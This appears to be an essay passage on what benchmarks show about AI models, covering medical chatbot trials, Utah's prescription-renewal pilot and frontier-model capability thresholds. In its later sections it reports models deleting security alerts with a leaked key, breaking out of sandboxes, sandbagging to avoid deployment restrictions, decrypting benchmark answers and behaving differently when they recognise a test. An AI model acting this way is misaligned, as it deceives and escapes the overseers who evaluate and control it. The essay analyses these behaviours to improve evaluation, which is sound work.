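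On those rough figures, the model with a user scored 60 points lower than the model alone, and about 25 of those points were lost before the model had named the right condition. Much of that loss counts against the models. A doctor who hears an incomplete history asks for the rest, and we expect that skill of anyone who passes the licensing exam. The models could answer from a complete history but were poor at obtaining one, which is the sort of gap Mitchell and other critics warn about. It is less clear whether to call this a failure of understanding, since no doctors tried to help these participants by text message for comparison.

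The other 35 points were lost because users did not pick the condition the model had named, which no test of the model alone could have measured. The trial is therefore mostly evidence against testing a model without its users, and it supports Ferrario and colleagues' view that the person and the system should be tested together. Using a second model to play the patient is cheaper, but when Bean's team tried it, the simulated patients did better than real people and did not reliably predict where real people would fail.

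Even with the whole scenario in front of them and no user to confuse them, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time. A developer could have discovered this without recruiting participants, by testing the models on the level of care, which patients have to decide, as well as on the diagnosis. The three models are from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and judge urgency better. Their higher exam scores don't show that they do, because licensing questions barely test either skill.

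Doctors don't automatically benefit from using a capable model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. A hospital that saw only the model's score would have expected its doctors to improve much more.

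### Fifteen clinics in Nairobi

A model did more good at Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year, see most of its patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes in the background and responds at each stage of a visit. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up marks a safety problem that she has to acknowledge before going on, but she still makes every decision.

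Penda based its decision to pilot the tool on a staff review of 100 randomly chosen cases in which clinicians had used an earlier version, not on an exam score. The reviewers gave 64 of the model's responses the top grade, 21 the next grade and 14 a neutral one. They couldn't assess the remaining case, and they found no harmful responses. With a sample of 99, the true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as about 3%, which would be alarming in a tool that treated patients by itself but is easier to accept in one that advises a clinician. Penda also considered speed, which no medical exam measures. It preferred a fast model to one that reasons at length, because advice is little use after the patient has left for the pharmacy.

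From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors assessed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that those without it made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 55%, so the reductions were roughly six and seven percentage points. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

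Whether patients benefited is less clear. When Penda telephoned them about eight days later, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Fewer than four in ten patients gave an answer, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A simple calculation from the published numbers gives a range for the tool's effect, from a slight increase in patients who hadn't improved to a reduction of about a quarter. So the study doesn't establish a health benefit, but it doesn't rule out a worthwhile one either.

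OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the doctors on the panel. Seven of the 18 authors work there, and another ten work for Penda. Hiding the groups from the panel protects against some bias, but two other problems remain. The panel saw only written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so part of the 32% fall in history-taking errors may be better record-keeping. Also, for the first month, clinicians who had the tool left only slightly fewer red warnings unresolved than the others would have done. Penda then coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions and told clinicians how they each compared with the rest. The errors fell further after that, but the study can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of these measures.

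The measured improvements were larger when language models, rather than doctors, assessed the visits. The reduction in treatment errors was 22% when assessed by GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, and 13% when assessed by doctors.

Penda's decision fits the defenders' view because nobody examined how GPT-4o reaches its advice. It also fits the third view because Penda collected separate evidence for separate claims: an audit before the pilot, a comparison of errors, and then calls to patients. It is still uncertain whether patients did better, which is the most important question, and a single benchmark score would have hidden that uncertainty.

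### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah went further than Penda by planning to eventually let a program make most of its decisions without a doctor seeing them first. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for a company in return for data. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot interviews patients about their medicines and decides whether to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The program can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it has to pass difficult cases to a doctor.

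Doctronic's proposal states that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary-care doctors in at least some areas, and people who can't get a renewal may stop taking medicine they need. But the evidence for the program came from urgent care, not renewals. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title, includes the company's summary of a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. Doctronic's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. In at least 18% of cases, then, the two agreed on the treatment but not on the diagnosis, which suggests that a treatment match was fairly easy to achieve.

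Company scientists wrote the study, and nobody had reviewed it independently, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. In the third view's terms, he was objecting to an extrapolation from urgent care to renewals. An urgent-care patient arrives with a new complaint, whereas the danger in a renewal is that something has changed since a doctor last saw the patient, and the patient doesn't think to mention it. But Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

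In addition to relying on the study, Utah required doctors to review the program's decisions in stages. It later used similar arrangements for other companies.

| Company and task | Doctor reviews before the prescription goes out | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 | Next 1,000 | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health, renewals | First 250 | Next 1,000 | A random sample each month |
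| Nolla Health, acne treatments | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month |

The state takes the reliabilist's approach. It lets the program do more as its record on the actual task grows, and it doesn't ask whether the program understands pharmacology. The quality of the decision then depends on how a good record is defined. Doctronic's proposal lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. For Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

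A program may easily reach high agreement with doctors on renewal requests. If doctors would approve 99% of requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 99% of the time and catch none of the dangerous ones. Doctronic has to report its agreement rates on approvals and refusals separately, which would expose such a program. A doctor who sees the program's recommendation first may also be inclined to accept it, so a fairer check would have her decide before seeing it.

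Reviews can also miss rare harms. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 would seriously injure someone. A review of 250 renewals would include no such case about 78% of the time, and a review of 1,250 would include none about 29% of the time. Both companies could pass every stage without anyone detecting the danger. Looking inside the program might reveal it, and so might testing the program on invented patients who have the problems doctors fear.

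### The licensing board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board had no part in the decision. Its chairman, the family doctor Alan Smith, told AP that he and his colleagues learned of the program from the news. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members signed a letter calling for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Smith gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

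The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the program was already operating at the standard of care. This justifies only the first stage, when nobody has to rely on the program because a doctor fully checks everything it produces. The board was worried about the later stages, and the state could address that worry only with the data it was still collecting.

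Neither side claimed that exam results would settle the matter. The board wanted doctors to assess patients and to review such proposals in advance. Its letter doesn't depend on Searle's kind of argument about understanding, and a test could address the point about ulcers.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the program had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit. In July, according to AP, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and the head of the office said the program was too cautious and often passed uncontroversial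 cases to doctors.

According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to move to the second stage. It now needs 250 within each group of medicines, and each group moves on separately. Under the old rule, a good record made up mostly of blood-pressure tablets could have moved blood thinners to the second stage as well. The new rule is a practical response to the generality problem because it makes the state specify what the program is reliable at. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the office extended it.

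Utah approved three more clinical pilots that month. One, Nolla's, lets a program choose a new treatment from eight acne creams and gels. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The state also announced a network of outside evaluators, who will assess products independently, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. These changes partly answer Bressman's objection, because a company's own study will no longer be the only evidence before a launch.

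### What other bodies accept

Utah's office states a general policy much like the charity's threshold. The more harm a wrong answer does, and the harder that harm is to undo, the more evidence the office wants. Starting with acne creams follows from that policy. Starting with a list of about 190 drugs that included blood thinners is harder to reconcile with it, unless one takes into account the doctor who checks each renewal.

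The federal Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had authorized no AI chatbots by July 2026, and AP describes its approach as hands-off. In January it had declined to comment on Doctronic, saying the matter was outside its purview. By declining to comment, it neither accepted nor rejected any kind of evidence.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practising medicine alone would have to be held to very high standards, "just as humans are", and that he doesn't think they can meet them. If he means the same standards, they include supervised work as well as exams. Utah's first stage is a crude version of that supervised work, much shorter than a doctor's training and limited to one narrow task. Whether 250 renewals are enough to reveal the program's weak points depends partly on how regular its mistakes are.

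Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objects that human review becomes occasional after the supervised stage. Suppose the program wrongly approves ten of the renewals it handles in a month. Reviewers who checked 10% of the renewals would miss all ten errors about 35% of the time, and those who checked 5% would miss them about 60% of the time. Over several months they would probably notice a steady error rate, but a sudden fault could cause harm before anyone noticed it.

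The most likely cause of a sudden fault is an update. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to feed clinical results back into the program's training and to revise its guidelines regularly. A reliabilist who wanted to keep the staged approach would send each substantially changed version back to the first stage, or at least test it on the renewals that doctors have already judged.

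## How the views are applied to the release of frontier models

Utah limited Doctronic's program to a list of drugs. A company that releases a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, has no such list, because the same model will draft letters, write software and answer questions about viruses. Developers therefore look for the few abilities that could do the most damage. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

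### Why high and low scores count differently

The charity wanted to be 90% sure of an answer before sending it to a tenant. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards should act on much less. Let *q* be the probability that a model has some dangerous ability, *h* the harm to expect if the company releases such a model without safeguards, and *s* the cost of the safeguards, including the honest work they obstruct. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth having when

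$$q > \frac{s}{h}$$

If the harm would be 100 times the cost, a 1% chance that the model is dangerous is enough.

A high score on a dangerous task easily raises the probability above 1%, almost regardless of how the model got it. Searle's room would be as dangerous as a chemist if it gave out correct instructions for a weapon. If the score is misleading, for example because the model memorized the solutions, the developer will have added unnecessary safeguards, which can make the model less useful. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead.

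A low score has to meet a stricter standard. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous and none of the other 80 can pass the test. If 90% of the dangerous models pass, 82 models fail and two of those (2.4%) are dangerous, so even a model that failed would need safeguards. The developer could leave them off only if fewer than about one in 25 dangerous models failed the test.

Tests miss dangerous models when the testers don't draw out the models' full abilities. Unlike the charity, a developer can't ignore an ability that appears only with a better prompt or more time, because an attacker may have both. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one of its biology tests, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which made it look weaker than it was.

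The test must also cover the abilities that could make a model dangerous. A model that can't answer written questions about a virus might still help someone who sends it a photograph of a failed experiment.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past attacks of this severity all required three skills, and OpenAI tests each with one benchmark.

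| Skill | Benchmark | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Professional-level hacking challenges | About the same | About the same |
| Consistency | 34 tasks on real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Complete attacks | 15 scenarios on simulated networks | 53% | 80% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI had judged its predecessor too inconsistent to rate High, but on the benchmark for consistency the two models differ by about three attempts in 102, which could be chance. The new model improved more clearly on complete attacks, solving 12 scenarios compared with its predecessor's eight.

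A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten would pass about 81% of the time. This scoring makes sense for assessing the risk from attackers, who can often keep trying, but not for choosing a program to write to tenants, since each tenant gets one letter.

Cheating on a test can also be evidence of a dangerous ability. In one scenario, the model found a key that the designers had mistakenly left exposed in a log, and used it to delete the alerts it had set off. Someone assessing whether the model could break into a computer system should count this as a success, though a user of the model should not. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model failed the scenario.

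OpenAI regards strong results on all three benchmarks as necessary for High but not sufficient. The simulated networks, for example, lacked the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the realistic multi-stage attacks set by Irregular, a security company that tested it independently. OpenAI only had to decide whether it could rule High out, and one failed test wasn't enough for that, though it would have counted heavily against a claim that the model was High.

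OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), but the system card states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this. OpenAI had classified the model as "high" as a precaution, and a reader who saw only the post would have thought the classification was a measured result.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's evidence about GPT-6 Astra was much stronger. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach the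 threshold.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. These flaws had been made public more recently. Astra did far better on them than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

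Memorization can't explain an attack on a flaw that nobody knew about. These results are about the best evidence a test of ability can provide, and they required no theory of how Astra thinks. However, the definition refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI describes expert tests on a browser and an operating system. It was reasonable to assume that the results extend to many systems when deciding to add safeguards, but a bank that wanted Astra to check all its own software would need more evidence.

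OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company reasons that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It argues that these weaknesses limit how far the model can stand in for scarce experts.

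The decision about CB-2 is the riskier kind because it relies on a model's failures. It also relies on a comparison with an earlier model, and a series of modest improvements can cross a threshold even if no single improvement looks decisive.

In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, and again decided that it was below CB-2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still cited barely relevant literature and overrated the novelty of small changes. The blogger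 agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed it. Without knowing that, outsiders can't tell whether the company is applying a fixed standard or adjusting it as models improve.

On releasing frontier models, people who take test scores at face value will be more cautious than sceptics, which reverses their usual positions. The sceptics' claim that models lack an expert's judgement, whatever they score, is a reason for fewer safeguards. A sceptic can avoid this conclusion by arguing that poor understanding makes a model unreliable, and that an unreliable assistant can still be dangerous to people other than its user.

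Anthropic also has a threshold for speeding up AI research. For Opus 5.5, it reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and said that external testing had produced consistent findings. METR (2026) did some of that testing, using five tasks over ten working days of access to the model. It stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Its findings therefore support the claim about research ability, but METR did not certify the decision.

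By November the evidence was closer to the threshold. According to thezvi, METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model of roughly similar ability, so it doesn't settle whether Mythos 5.2 crosses the threshold. But if the threshold is a doubling, an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 can't rule out a crossing, and ruling that out was the standard OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex.

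### Beginners in a laboratory

None of these tests measures whether a person who meant harm could use what the model knows. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

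The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a type common in gene therapy. Four people in the group with the models (5.2%) completed it, as did five in the group without them (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with the models (about 21 people) and 12% without.

So few people finished that the trial reveals little about the core sequence. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been, or more than doubled it. If they had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

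Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Of the people with the models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

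The models did well on biology benchmarks, and Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Benchmark questions come from experts, who use the right terms and notice a bad answer, while beginners often can't do either. Beginners may also fail to get information that a model could provide. The models frequently gave incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a pipette. Bean's team found a similar gap when patients consulted chatbots that did well when tested alone.

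Between the second week and the eighth, people without a model became more convinced that one would have helped, while those who had one became less convinced that it did. This is a reason for caution about the judgments of the experts who tested Mythos 5.2. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, but they had not tried to do the work without it.

A trial like this would be a good reason for the charity not to buy the product, but it doesn't justify removing safeguards. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. More practised users might have got more help from the models. But participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so someone starting from nothing would have found the work harder. No comparable trial of 2026 models was known by October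 2026, so developers are making decisions about much stronger models without direct evidence of what beginners can do with them.

### Benchmarks in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses benchmarks for a less demanding purpose, to help decide which general-purpose models need closer supervision. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this "systemic risk" class if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models based on criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is benchmarks and other evaluations of what a model can do, including how many tasks it manages without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use. The rest are its size, its training data, the computing power used to train it, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how many businesses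 and individuals use it.

The annex sets no pass mark on any benchmark. A model can fall under the rules because of the computing power used to train it, before anyone has tested it, and a developer who thinks it should be exempt has to make the case. As with the developers' own thresholds, doubt counts in favour of precaution. Once a model is in the class, its developer must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. The evaluation matters because the annex's criteria cover a model's abilities, the resources that went into it and its reach, but not how it tends to behave.

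### What a model can do and what it will do

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows that it can turn a flaw into an attack, but not whether it would attack something without being asked. Models sometimes do this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

OpenAI then built a test on the hardest tasks from that evaluation. A model could work on the assigned problem, which might be impossible, or attack the security systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In another test, OpenAI blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the block. On this evidence, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best follows its developers' and users' intentions.

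The more capable model behaved better, so a score for ability can't replace a test of conduct. Conduct can also change from one version to the next. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

OpenAI could act on that result without knowing why the model overstepped. Bad conduct in a test is like success at a dangerous task, because in both cases the model has done the thing that worries people. Good conduct is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test, and the same is true of a low score on a dangerous task.

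### Models that recognize a test

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, its conduct during tests may differ from its conduct at other times. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one of OpenAI's training runs.

This strikes at the hold-out principle, the main argument for relying on scores. If a model treats tests as a separate kind of case, they are no longer a random sample of real use, and more of them won't help. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *r* in real use, recognizes a share *a* of its tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The testers will see a rate of

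$$(1-a)\,r$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, but never in those it recognizes as tests. Its true rate of misbehavior is 2% if it recognizes half the tests, and 10% if it recognizes nine tenths. This calculation assumes that the tests it recognizes are otherwise like the rest, but the scenarios that offer the most obvious temptation are probably the easiest to recognize.

Recent results from Anthropic show how hard it is to interpret an improved test result. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often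 than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole fall. If Mythos 5.1 had recognized none of its tests and the two models were really equally prone to escape, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognize about 85% of the scenarios and behave perfectly in all of those. Since Mythos 5.1 presumably recognized some of its tests too, the required share is higher. That is possible, but a real improvement seems to be at least part of the explanation.

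Evaluation awareness can also distort scores for ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized which web research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Its score therefore overstated its skill at research, though the cases are some evidence of its other skills.

The opposite distortion, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, is more worrying for thresholds. Researchers call this sandbagging. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did it on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases the model's written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Counting refusals as successes corrects for a model that openly declines to answer, but not for one that gives a wrong answer on purpose. Apollo rated the model's deceptive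 behaviour as low overall, but even occasional sandbagging weakens any decision that depends on a model's failures.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model can recognize a test without writing anything about it, so Anthropic also looks at the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript from the company's conduct audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to something it chose to do. cheema (2026) sets out the company's results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

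| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

These percentages aren't comparable with those from Apollo and OpenAI, which came from another company's model and a different method. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model so far, but by this measure, awareness of being tested influenced a choice in more than a third of its transcripts.

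Cheema objects that Anthropic hasn't reported how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much. A model that thinks it is being tested might behave unusually well, which would make the audit too favourable, or it might take risks because it believes nothing real is at stake, which would make the audit too harsh. Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage it to behave the same whether or not it is being tested, but the 43% figure doesn't show whether it does.

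To test whether awareness of being evaluated changes a model's behavior, researchers could suppress the internal signs of that awareness, rerun the same scenarios and compare what the model does. They would also have to check that the suppression hadn't damaged anything else. Measurements of these signs may also miss some awareness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

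A defender of scores can instead judge a model by its conduct in real use, which requires no access to its internals. Utah does this by having doctors review renewals in stages, and OpenAI similarly monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and stops those that look unauthorized. Records of real use avoid much of the problem with tests, although a model that knows it is monitored might behave differently. They work well for harm that is frequent and reversible. An attack on a power grid could do serious harm before there was any record to learn from, so a developer has to decide beforehand, using tests that the model may have recognized. Knowledge of the mechanism is most useful for that decision. A person who knew she was being watched would be just as hard to judge, so the need for this knowledge has little to do with whether the model understands anything.
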